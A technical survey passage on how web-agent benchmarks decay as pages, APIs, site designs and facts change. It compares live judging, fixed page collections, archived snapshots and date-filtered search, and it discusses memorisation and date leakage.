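*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. Each task has a list of conditions that any acceptable result must meet, rather than a reference answer. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats. It can choose any flats whose costs stay within the limits and whose own listings support the stated rent and availability date.

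A program checks things like arithmetic and format. A judge model then opens the pages the agent cited, as they are on the day of judging, and checks whether they support its claims. Using these findings, the judge marks each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the final score is the weighted average of these marks.

To measure the effect of time, Huang and colleagues kept one set of results for all 77 tasks and had it judged immediately, again after 20 days and again after 30 days. The score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% and then to 61.42%.

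| Interval | Points lost | Points lost per day | Share of the remaining score lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 20 | 5.97 | 0.30 | 0.45% |
| Days 20 to 30 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.26% |
| All 30 days | 7.56 | 0.25 | 0.39% |

The judge's scores vary too little to explain the overall fall. When it scored another fixed set of results five times, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%. The slowdown after day 20 is less certain. A steady loss over the 30 days would have given about 63.9% on day 20, only 0.9 points above the actual score, and a few sites being down that day could account for the difference. The slowdown fits the idea that the most fragile pages fail first, but three measurements can't establish it.

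In a separate test, the team altered single values in agents' claims, such as prices, and the judge missed 14% of the alterations. The true loss of support may therefore be somewhat larger than the measured loss.

New runs did not show the same decline. The team ran three agents based on OpenAI's Codex software twice, 30 days apart, and had each run judged promptly. There was no systematic fall, and the agents' ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings held. (Three agents on 77 tasks give only 231 pairs, so the 342 must include some other comparison.)

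The tasks were therefore still valid after a month, but many of the old results were not. If the benchmark's makers had saved the first recommendations as an answer key, part of it would have been out of date within weeks, because an answer key also records what someone found on the web on a particular day. Judging each claim against the current page avoids this problem.

### Why the score has no general half-life

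The old results lost 11% of their score in 30 days, while 12% of undated Mind2Web tasks became impossible in a year. If the score kept falling by the same percentage each day, it would halve in about six months. But the rate may not stay the same, and the half-life can't be assumed to hold for other benchmarks.

One reason is that many of the tasks concern prices, listings and availability, which websites change all the time. GAIA looked for answers that would stay the same, and its estimated loss is only 2% to 4% a year.

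Another reason is that the score gives partial credit. A fall of 7.6 points could mean that a few results became useless or that many became slightly worse, and only the first would resemble the loss of whole tasks. Some of the credit, such as that for a correct sum or a well-organised table, can't decay. The lowest mark for each part is 1 out of 5, so a result in the required format can't score below 20%. Using a half-life assumes that the quantity eventually falls to zero, which this score can't do.

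The apparent speed of decay also depends on how the benchmark turns scores into passes. Huang and colleagues normally count a task as passed if it scores at least 85% and no part gets less than 3. Across the 19 agents on their main leaderboard, 31.7% of runs meet this standard, but only 18.4% would if the threshold were 90%. So even a five-point fall in every score would cut the pass rate to roughly 18.4%, a loss of more than 40% of the passes.

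Missing pages have a weaker effect here than they would on a benchmark with stored answers. If the judge can't open a cited page, it records the claim as unverified instead of false, then decides how much the missing evidence matters. The 11% combines the effects of changed facts, rewritten pages and pages the judge couldn't open, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Requests to online tools

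Many agents get information from the web through an *API* rather than by opening pages. An API is an interface that lets one program request data or an action from another. A benchmark that relies on APIs can decay in much the same way as one that relies on pages.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, found signs of this in ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use thousands of real APIs. They reran four combinations of model and method some months after the benchmark's release, and all four scored lower than originally reported. The largest fall was for a model called ToolLLaMA, from 57% to 34%.

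These drops may be partly noise. ChatGPT's score with the same search method as ToolLLaMA fell from 54.5% to 53.2%, but three identical runs of that combination on one day ranged from 46.5% to 55%. ToolLLaMA's drop of 23 points is probably too large to be noise alone.

They also tested 16,464 of the APIs, and only 44.4% responded successfully. However, 4,247 of the failures came from an error in how the benchmark had processed its own copy of the documentation, not from decay. Excluding those cases, about 60% of the APIs worked. Many of the remaining failures were connection problems or missing permissions. Only 1,174 failures, about 7% of the APIs tested, had error messages indicating a missing API or changed parameters, the clearest signs of decay.

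In another experiment, Guo and colleagues made 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools return a failure message, and the same agents scored considerably lower. When they replaced the missing responses with stored ones, or with ones that a language model generated from the documentation, the scores were almost the same as with all the tools working. GPT-4 scored 69.9% with half the tools switched off and their responses replaced, compared with 69.7% with all of them on.

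However, made-up responses only have to be plausible. Guo and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that returns a reasonable temperature instead of the real one. Such a test can show whether an agent uses tools sensibly, but not whether it finds the true answer. The same is true of *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), a later version that uses a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

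### What changes when the interface stays the same

*LiveMCPBench* (2025) presents the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a solution to unstable interfaces. MCP is a standard way for agents to use external tools, which run on *MCP servers*. A uniform interface should make requests less likely to break, but the information the tools return can still change.

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change. They had recorded every request and response as agents completed tasks on live MCP servers. A program then resent the requests from 246 of these recordings, up to three per server, without using an AI model, so the agent's choices couldn't affect the outcome.

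Of the 938 calls that completed and had a classifiable result, 33% returned the same response as before and 67% succeeded but returned a different one. Four calls (0.4%), all on geography and weather servers, failed because the interface had changed or the data they needed had vanished. An earlier, narrower measurement found that 36% of responses were identical.

The rate varied greatly by subject, as these examples show:

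| Subject | Completed calls | Identical | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% | 64% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% | 75% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% |

Kamiński and colleagues attribute the stability of developer tools to their content, which usually has version numbers and is rarely rewritten. The low figures for science and government come from sources that rank search results, so a new paper or dataset can change the response to an old query. The 90% is based on only 29 calls, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

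The overall figure depends heavily on legal sources, which account for 46% of the completed calls. Without them, about 38% of the responses would have been identical. Many of the legal servers come from one publisher, and some reproduced their responses perfectly while others almost never did.

Another 320 calls failed for reasons the program couldn't identify. The team left these out of the percentages because a temporary network fault isn't decay. If all of them were permanent failures, the broken share would be 26% instead of 0.4%. The experiment therefore gives a much better estimate of how often responses change than of how often tools stop working. Repeating the failed calls over several hours would have narrowed this range, but the team allowed only one retry.

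Kamiński and colleagues don't state how much time passed between recording and repeating the calls, so their figures don't give a loss rate. Some tools may never return the same response twice, because each response includes the time of the request or a random identifier. An unknown part of the 67% may therefore be unrelated to the passage of time. Repeating each call within seconds of the original would have been a useful control for this.

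### When a changed response changes the answer

A changed response doesn't necessarily make a stored answer wrong. One task in *DynamicMCPBench* asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, using their latest share data, quarterly earnings and a year of share prices. On the next trading day, the year of prices starts and ends a day later, so the response is different. A stored answer that gives Apple's current share price is probably wrong by then, but one that names which of the three shares rose most over the year is probably still right. A request for last year's balance sheet may return the same figures for months.

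The 67% may include many trivial differences, like the 76% of linked pages that Jones and colleagues counted as changed. Finding out how many answers had expired would require checking whether each new response still supported the old answer.

An identical response isn't proof that the answer is still right, either, because the tool may be using outdated data.

The scoring rule also affects how much a changed response matters. Kamiński and colleagues check whether the agent called suitable tools with the right arguments and whether certain required values appeared, instead of grading its final answer against a stored one. New data can make a required value unavailable without making a correct choice of tool wrong. To keep conditions equal for all agents, the team runs its leaderboard on recorded responses instead of the live servers.

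### The same tasks on redesigned websites

Changes in layout are harder to isolate because a real site usually changes its content as well. *TimeWarp* separates the two by rebuilding an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version, and only the design, the page code and the steps needed to use the site differ.

The first five versions imitate web design from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is a plain design that doesn't represent any period. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. In the fifth version of the news site, the agent must click an icon before it can type a search, and the fifth version of the shop has pop-up advertisements.

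Of the 231 goals, 103 are for testing and the rest are for training. Fixed rules score almost all the goals using the agent's final answer, so a redesign can't break the checking program. The experiment therefore measures only how the design affects the agent and leaves out broken checking programs, which are one real cause of decay.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks that agents completed, averaged over three runs. Some agents read the page's code, some saw screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, and some read a text outline like the one browsers provide for screen readers.

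| Agent and what it saw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshots | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B, text outline | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Same model, trained on version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
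| Same model, trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Design made the most difference to agents that relied on screenshots. Qwen-3 VL 8B's score varied by 18.8 points with labelled screenshots but only 7.4 with page code. With 103 test goals, chance could produce a spread of several points, so the page-code result is weak evidence of an effect, but the spread with screenshots is much too large to be due to chance.

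A redesign can also change which agent scores higher. With labelled screenshots, Gemma beat Qwen on the three oldest designs and lost to it on the other three. Every task stayed valid, so *v* in the score formula was 100% throughout, but *a* changed by a different amount for each agent. Scores from before and after the redesign would therefore not be comparable, even though a check of whether the tasks were still possible would find no problem.

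Training on a single design made an agent less adaptable. Qwen-3 4B trained on the oldest sites scored 23.0% on them but 9.7% on the fifth version of the sites, about half the score of the untrained model. Training on five versions gave much steadier results, including on the sixth, which the model had not seen. An agent trained on recordings from a benchmark's original sites may therefore see its score drop more after a redesign than one with broader training.

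These differences can't be converted into a yearly loss. The fourth encyclopedia design represents 2005 to 2022 and the fifth represents 2023 to 2025, so a benchmark might run for years without a major redesign and then be affected all at once. The change from the fourth design to the fifth is probably the most relevant to current websites. It reduced the score by about a third for both agents that used labelled screenshots, and by about a sixth for Qwen with page code.

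The rebuilt sites are approximations. *TimeWarp* based them on archived pages but had to reconstruct the 2001 encyclopedia's article pages from its main page. Measurements of the page code show that the versions follow known trends, such as the move away from table-based layouts, but not that each version matches a real site from its period.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks on each of the six versions, which suggests that the designs didn't make the tasks much harder for them. The rates are identical partly because of how they were measured. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only the tasks they had failed and some of the harder ones on all six.

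All the agents in the main comparison were small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so stronger agents may cope better with redesigns. GPT-5, which the team used to produce training examples, completed 98.6% of the training tasks across all six versions when it had human-refined plans with checkpoints. In a smaller trial without that help, it completed 60% to 70%.

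## Fixed page collections with their own search engine

A benchmark can replace the live web with a fixed collection of pages, so that changes to the web don't make scores hard to compare. Its developers save the pages, build a search index over them and give every agent the same search tool. Agents can open only the pages that the tool returns.

For the lighthouse question, the collection would include a copy of the heritage trust's page saved while it gives the number seven. If the trust later rebuilds its site, blocks automated access or opens an eighth lighthouse, an agent will still find a page that supports the reference answer, even if that answer is no longer true of the islands. An agent that learned about the eighth lighthouse in training and answers "eight" despite the stored page will be marked wrong.

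### How 1,266 questions became 830

The questions in BrowseComp come with answers but no record of the pages that support them. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, had to reconstruct that evidence before they could store it. They worked in four steps:

1. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and told it to find supporting pages. For each clue in the question, o3 had to list a web address and the evidence on that page.
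2. A program downloaded the listed pages and extracted their text.
3. Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking the results. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the evidence was enough to answer the whole question. If it wasn't, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up.
4. To make the evidence harder to find, another model broke each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team saved up to 100 Google results for each. These misleading pages, or *hard negatives*, cover similar subjects.

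The finished collection has 100,195 pages. On average, each question has about six pages of evidence, three of which contain the final answer, and 76 hard negatives.

| Stage | Questions lost | Questions left | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by o3 | 124 | 1,142 | Badly formatted output, or o3 declined to answer |
| Download | 137 | 1,005 | At least one listed page failed to download |
| Human check | 175 | 830 | Students couldn't complete the evidence |

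The total loss of 34% isn't a rate of decay. If decay had caused all of it in the four months between the release of BrowseComp in April 2025 and BrowseComp-Plus in August, the half-life would be under seven months. GAIA, by comparison, seems to lose 2% to 4% of its questions a year.

Most of the losses probably reflect the limits of the method. o3 had made up some of the addresses that failed to download. Others may have worked in a normal browser but not for the download program. A single missing page also removed the whole question, so if o3 listed about six pages per question, a failure rate of 2% per page would explain the 12% lost at that stage. Students who gave up on a question may just have needed more time, since the questions were designed to be very hard.

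The 830 remaining questions also don't show how many of the original pages survived. Nobody knows which pages the question writers used, so o3 and the students may have found substitutes for pages that had already disappeared. The selection favours questions whose evidence o3 could find, and these are probably easier than the rest.

Chen and colleagues checked the result by giving GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to find the evidence by keyword search. People reviewed the remaining questions and judged the evidence sufficient for those too. This shows that the stored pages support the stored answers, but not that each answer is the only one that fits. Zhao and colleagues later found errors of either kind in about 5% of the questions.

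### The same pages with different search tools

A fixed collection lets testers change the search engine while the pages stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with an *embedding* model. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, while an embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers and ranks pages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Switching from BM25 to the embedding model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4's from 15.5% to 36.1%.

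Much of keyword search's poor performance on these questions came from how the agents used it. They saw only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each of the top five results, although the average page has over 5,000 words. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted BM25 for long documents, kept up to 1,000 results per search and let the agent browse the list and open pages. With these changes, GPT-5 did slightly better with keyword search than it had with embeddings.

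In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 three systems for searching and reading, including their own, also called CORE, which returns only the most relevant snippet of each passage.

| Model | Search tools | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original keyword search | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | Original embedding search | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | Adjusted keyword search with browsing | 74.6% |
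| GPT-5.4 | Adjusted keyword search with browsing | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenResearcher | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE | 94.9% |

The first two rows are the original runs from Chen and colleagues, but Hsu and colleagues rescored them with a different judge model, which raised both scores by two to three points.

GPT-5.4 thus scored from 73% to 95% on identical questions and pages. Part of that range may come from the judge models and the five-minute limit that Hsu and colleagues set for each question. But the last three rows differ by ten points even though they share a judge and an index. Scores on a fixed collection are therefore comparable only if the testers also fix the tools and the judge, or at least report them. The range of tools may grow. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the stored BrowseComp-Plus files with terminal commands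 and no index.

The 94.9% is also close to the highest score an agent could expect if 5% of the questions are faulty and earn no credit. BrowseComp-Plus may have little room left to distinguish the best agents, even though none of its pages have decayed.

### General collections and commercial search

Chen and colleagues chose their pages to suit the questions, whereas *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a search engine over two existing collections. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million pages from 2022 that a commercial search engine had rated as likely to satisfy users, including pages from Wikipedia, major news outlets and other popular sites. The other is a part of FineWeb with over 180 million English pages that Common Crawl collected in December 2024. These pages are more recent, but their quality varies more.

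A repeated query returns the same ranking because the pages and the index don't change. A second tool returns the stored text for any address in the collection, so a judge model can check an agent's citations against the version the agent saw. This avoids the loss seen in *EverydayBench*, where the judge opened the live pages.

Ning and colleagues tested whether this search engine could replace commercial ones. They took 1,000 complex queries from Bing's search logs and had each system answer each one twice, once with its usual commercial search and once with DeepResearchGym. A judge model then counted how many key points each answer included from the pages that Bing users had clicked.

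| System | Key points covered, commercial search (%) | Key points covered, DeepResearchGym (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The ranking hardly changed, since the only two systems that swapped places had been practically tied. But the comparison favours DeepResearchGym, because the clicked pages came from ClueWeb22, the collection used in this test. The collection therefore already contained the material needed for a good score, which may be why four of the five systems did better with it than with commercial search. Queries about events after 2022 would be a harder test.

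Although the averages were similar, a system whose citations supported its claims well on a query with one search engine did not reliably do as well on that query with the other. DeepResearchGym therefore seems good enough for comparing systems over many queries, but not for predicting how a system would handle a particular query on the live web.

### What stored pages leave out

A general collection may not contain the evidence for obscure questions. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to move the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents gathered for training language models. They kept a question only if they could find support for every clue. In their first release, 57 of the 830 questions passed with their original wording. A later release has 80, but the team reworded, narrowed or removed a clue in more than half of them.

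The keyword search will have missed some evidence that was in the collection. Even so, keeping only 7% of the questions suggests that a collection can be thousands of times larger than BrowseComp-Plus and still lack many of the pages needed to answer hard questions.

Gathering pages around the questions solves this problem but makes the search unrealistically easy. Nearly every page in BrowseComp-Plus was included because it relates to some question, whereas an agent on the live web must find evidence among billions of unrelated pages. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* raises the same objection and offers BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a set of questions to be answered by searching all of English Wikipedia.

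Chen and colleagues tested the effect of collection size by adding 9.7 million general web pages, making the collection about 97 times larger, though they report a factor of 10. With embedding search, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With keyword search, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because the larger collection gave BM25 a better estimate of which words are rare. They concluded that the original size was sufficient, but they tested only two weak agents, both of which made fewer than two searches per question, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search persistently.

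Results for a stronger agent suggest that size matters more. GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus but 68.4% on the 57 questions moved to ClimbMix. The 57 are not a random sample of the 830, and their evidence comes from different pages, so the larger collection may not explain the whole drop. With so few questions, the 68.4% score also has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Stored pages also limit how an agent can solve a question. If the builders saved only the heritage trust's page, an agent that sensibly looks for a travel guide would succeed on the live web but find nothing in the collection. Missing pages can also hide the flaw in a question that has two correct answers, because an agent that thinks of the second may have no page to confirm it.

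Fixed collections don't cover recent events. One question in CMASS was about petrol prices from 2020 to 2023, but the stored table ended in April 2023, so the team shortened the period. Switching to a newer collection brings back the problem of changed facts. HotpotQA, an older question set, has a question about how many times Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize, with five as the reference answer. ClimbMix, the newer collection, also includes her 2019 shortlisting for *The Testaments*, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues dropped the question.

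Fixed collections usually keep only a page's text, so they suit questions but not tasks carried out on a website. For example, an agent can't filter the interactive map on a lighthouse trust's website to show lighthouses open to visitors. It can find out which are open only if the saved text includes that information. It also can't add a ferry crossing to a basket.

### Answers learned in training

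A test with a fixed page collection still gets easier as newer models learn more facts in training, because they can answer more of the questions without searching. A rising score may therefore reflect better memory instead of better searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this with an altered version of BrowseComp-Plus that omits every page labelled as evidence or as containing the answer, leaving only the irrelevant and misleading pages. Six models searched this collection as usual and, in a separate test, answered without any tools. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as correct if at least one attempt was right.

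| Model | Correct without tools (%) | Correct with search but no supporting pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The models still answered 6.2% of the questions correctly with the supporting pages removed. Most of these answers must have come from memory or lucky guesses, although some of the remaining pages may contain unlabelled evidence.

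The 26.1% is probably a better indication of how much the models knew, though it is still generous because it allows four guesses. But in an ordinary run the supporting pages are available, so a model that half remembers an answer can use them to confirm it.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% as a sign that agents depend on search to confirm answers they already have, and that unhelpful results lead them away from correct ones. This may be true, but the instructions also differed. Without tools, the models were told to give their best guess when uncertain, while the standard search instructions stressed checking sources and warned against unsupported speculation. Some models may have had the right answer but withheld it because they found no evidence, as a careful researcher should. Running both tests with the same instructions about guessing would show how much of the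 drop is due to searching.

The share of questions that models can answer from memory varies widely. Vuong and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch 30B, a fairly small model trained for research tasks, answered only 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools and 80.1% with CORE, so for that model the benchmark still mainly tests search. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran the same comparison with three other models on the 80 questions they had moved to ClimbMix, with one attempt per question.

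| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 80 | 22 of 80 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 9 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, could answer more than half of the questions from memory. The share would probably be lower for the full 830 questions, because models are more likely to have learned facts that appear in a collection of training text.

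A simple formula shows how memory affects the score. If an agent knows a share *q* of the answers and finds a share *s* of the rest by searching, then

score = *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

If *s* stays at 60% while *q* rises from 5% to 50%, the score rises from 62% to 80%, although the agent is no better at searching. For GPT-6.1 Sol, *q* is 52.5% and the score is 85%, so *s* is about 68%, assuming that searching never made it abandon an answer it knew.

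Memory can also distort comparisons between agents. Gemma's score with search is 11 points higher than Qwen's, but both gained nine questions from searching. The counts are small, and Qwen's result without tools is probably too low because Qwen ran out of space before answering 25 questions. Still, the 11-point lead isn't good evidence that Gemma searches better.

Subtracting the score without tools doesn't fully remove the effect of memory, because what a model remembers also guides its search. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that more than half of the agents' queries on BrowseComp-Plus were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in the search results. A model that can't name the answer may still know enough to guess a likely candidate and check it. This is a useful skill, but an agent that succeeds this way may do much worse on a subject it knows nothing about.

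A model can know an answer without having seen the question. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 42 of the 80 questions without tools, although only 37 still had their original wording. This is weak evidence against pure memorisation, since nearly all the altered questions kept their old answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that some developers have trained agents directly on BrowseComp-Plus questions, or on new questions generated from them and the stored pages. A public collection makes this easy because it provides the questions, the evidence and a free search environment together.

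Models can rarely answer newly written questions about recent, little-known facts from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on those in *LiveBrowseComp*. But a collection saved before the events can't contain the evidence for such questions. Switching to them therefore also requires gathering new pages, and the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

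## Archived pages served as of a past date

An evaluation can also keep its answers from expiring by letting the agent search much as it would on the live web, but showing it each page as it was on an earlier date. A fixed collection, by contrast, has its own search engine, which ranks only the stored pages. An agent looking up the Norrey Islands' lighthouses would find the heritage trust's old page and the travel guides of the time, none of which mention the eighth lighthouse. This works only if someone saved the right pages at the right time and the agent sees nothing newer.

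### How RetroSearch works

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with RetroSearch, a system of this kind. The benchmark has 89 research tasks, such as finding the total number of recalls for one class of medical device. It comes from FutureSearch, a company that does research with AI agents, and about 40% of the tasks are based on work for its clients.

Bosse and colleagues save pages when they create a task, before any agent attempts it. A program first searches for background on the subject, then uses what it finds to generate more specific searches, which lead to others. For a task about notable cybersecurity incidents, it goes on to search for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports. It then downloads the pages these searches return. The team chose not to use an agent for this, because an agent might have saved mainly the pages that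 similar agents would look for later.

| Type of task | Tasks | Stored pages per task (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number | 18 | 15,284 | 5,000–39,000 |
| Find a dataset | 12 | 20,627 | 10,000–37,000 |
| Find the original source of a claim | 11 | 38,518 | 15,000–63,000 |
| Judge whether a claim is true | 12 | 9,993 | 4,000–22,000 |
| Derive a number from other figures | 10 | 17,042 | 6,000–27,000 |
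| Gather evidence | 9 | 110,946 | 44,000–189,000 |
| List things that fit a description | 10 | 15,940 | 6,000–35,000 |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | 15,233 | 5,000–25,000 |

A typical evidence-gathering task has more stored pages than all of BrowseComp-Plus, which has about 100,000 pages for 830 questions. Agents can also open pages saved for other tasks if those pages date from the permitted period.

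When an agent searches, RetroSearch takes these steps:

1. It sends the query to Google and gets today's results.
2. It looks up each result in its own database, with Common Crawl as a fallback.
3. It drops every result that has no stored copy.
4. A language model writes a new snippet (the short preview under a search result) from the first 5,096 characters of the stored text. Google's own snippet could describe a newer version of the page.
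5. It returns the remaining results in Google's usual format, and the agent can open the stored pages.

Because the search is live, the stored copies don't fully protect the benchmark from link rot. Suppose the heritage trust moves its lighthouse page to a new address a year after the crawl. Google now returns the new address, and RetroSearch drops that result because it has no copy from there. The old copy is still in the database, but no search leads to it. A page that disappears will also drop out of Google's results eventually. If 5% of pages go missing each year, searches could miss about a tenth of the stored pages after two years. Newer pages also take up places in the live results, and RetroSearch removes them, which leaves the agent a shorter list.

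### The same models on live and stored pages

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models on the live web and with RetroSearch, making two attempts per task in each setting. Two of the 11 are repeats of other models in the set with extended reasoning switched off. All the results were collected within two months, so the web had little time to change. The comparison therefore mainly measures what agents lose by using stored pages, not how much decay the stored pages prevent.

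| Model | Live web | Stored pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
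| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

The average score fell by about 0.03, from 0.39 to 0.35. The models' order hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.92, and 49 of the 55 pairs of models kept their order. But much of this agreement comes from the wide gap between the strong and the weak models. Among the five that scored highest on the live web, the rank correlation is only 0.36. RetroSearch can therefore separate good agents from poor ones, but this test gives little reason to trust its ranking of the best.

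Nine of the 11 scores were lower on stored pages, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 did better. With only 89 tasks, a change of a few hundredths for one model may well be noise, but the overall fall is less likely to be. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the crawl may have missed relevant pages. The rewritten snippets could also have lowered scores, because they never include a figure that appears far down a long page.

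Missing pages can also make a task easier. The makers of a crawl know the route to the right answer and are likely to include it, but not every outdated or unreliable page that might mislead an agent. Stored pages also never time out or show a CAPTCHA. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that a more capable agent might try an approach that the crawl's makers didn't anticipate. As with fixed collections, agents could read pages but not click on anything.

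### Date filters and leakage

A much simpler way to imitate an earlier web is to use a search engine's date filter. This is common in forecasting tests, where an agent predicts an event whose outcome the tester already knows. Such tests are also good for detecting date leakage, because an agent that has seen the outcome becomes suspiciously accurate.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

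Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the agent gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They set each filter to the day the question opened, collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model check the pages for information from after that day.

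| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

The last two rows are high partly because each question had so many pages. The model's ratings are also imperfect, exactly matching human ratings for 76% of a sample of 134 pages. But even if the model misjudged a fair number of pages, a date filter clearly can't recreate the earlier web.

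Date-limited searches leak later information mainly because the filter uses a page's supposed publication date, while the agent reads the page as it is now. One search with a 2021 limit returned a missile database first published in 2017, which listed launches up to 2023. Another returned an old article with a box of related stories that mentioned a recent missile test. Some pages showed the wrong date for their last update. Others revealed the answer by what they left out, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

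Leakage increases with the age of the question. Later information appeared in 27% of Google's results for questions opened in 2025, but in 46% for those from 2021 and 2022. Content drift explains this, because the edits that remove old answers from the live web also add newer information to pages that are supposed to date from before the edits.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 questions with at least one page that gave the answer. A language model scored 0.24 (lower is better) with pages free of later information, no better than with no pages, and 0.11 with only the pages that gave strong hints or the answer. Leaks would probably inflate accuracy less in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak and gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of harmless ones.

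### Tests of a dated snapshot

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar checks on a service that stores old versions of pages. Agents working on its 26 long engineering tasks can search a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026, supplied by the search company Exa. The date limit applies to every request, and the service never substitutes a live page for a missing copy.

In tests, the service returned none of 1,100 objects created after the chosen dates, so it probably returns fewer than 0.3% of such objects. In a separate audit, 4 of 600 search sessions (0.7%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 1.7%) returned content that was too recent or impossible to date. Three were among the 300 sessions about research papers, and one was among the 300 about code libraries. Papers and code usually have clear dates or version numbers, so the rate could be higher for news sites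 or statistical pages.

The third check used 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The price of a bet is the crowd's estimate of the probability. A model that searched the snapshot scored level with the market's price at the chosen date. When the search used only a publication-date filter, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, most likely because it was reading about events that happened after the chosen date.

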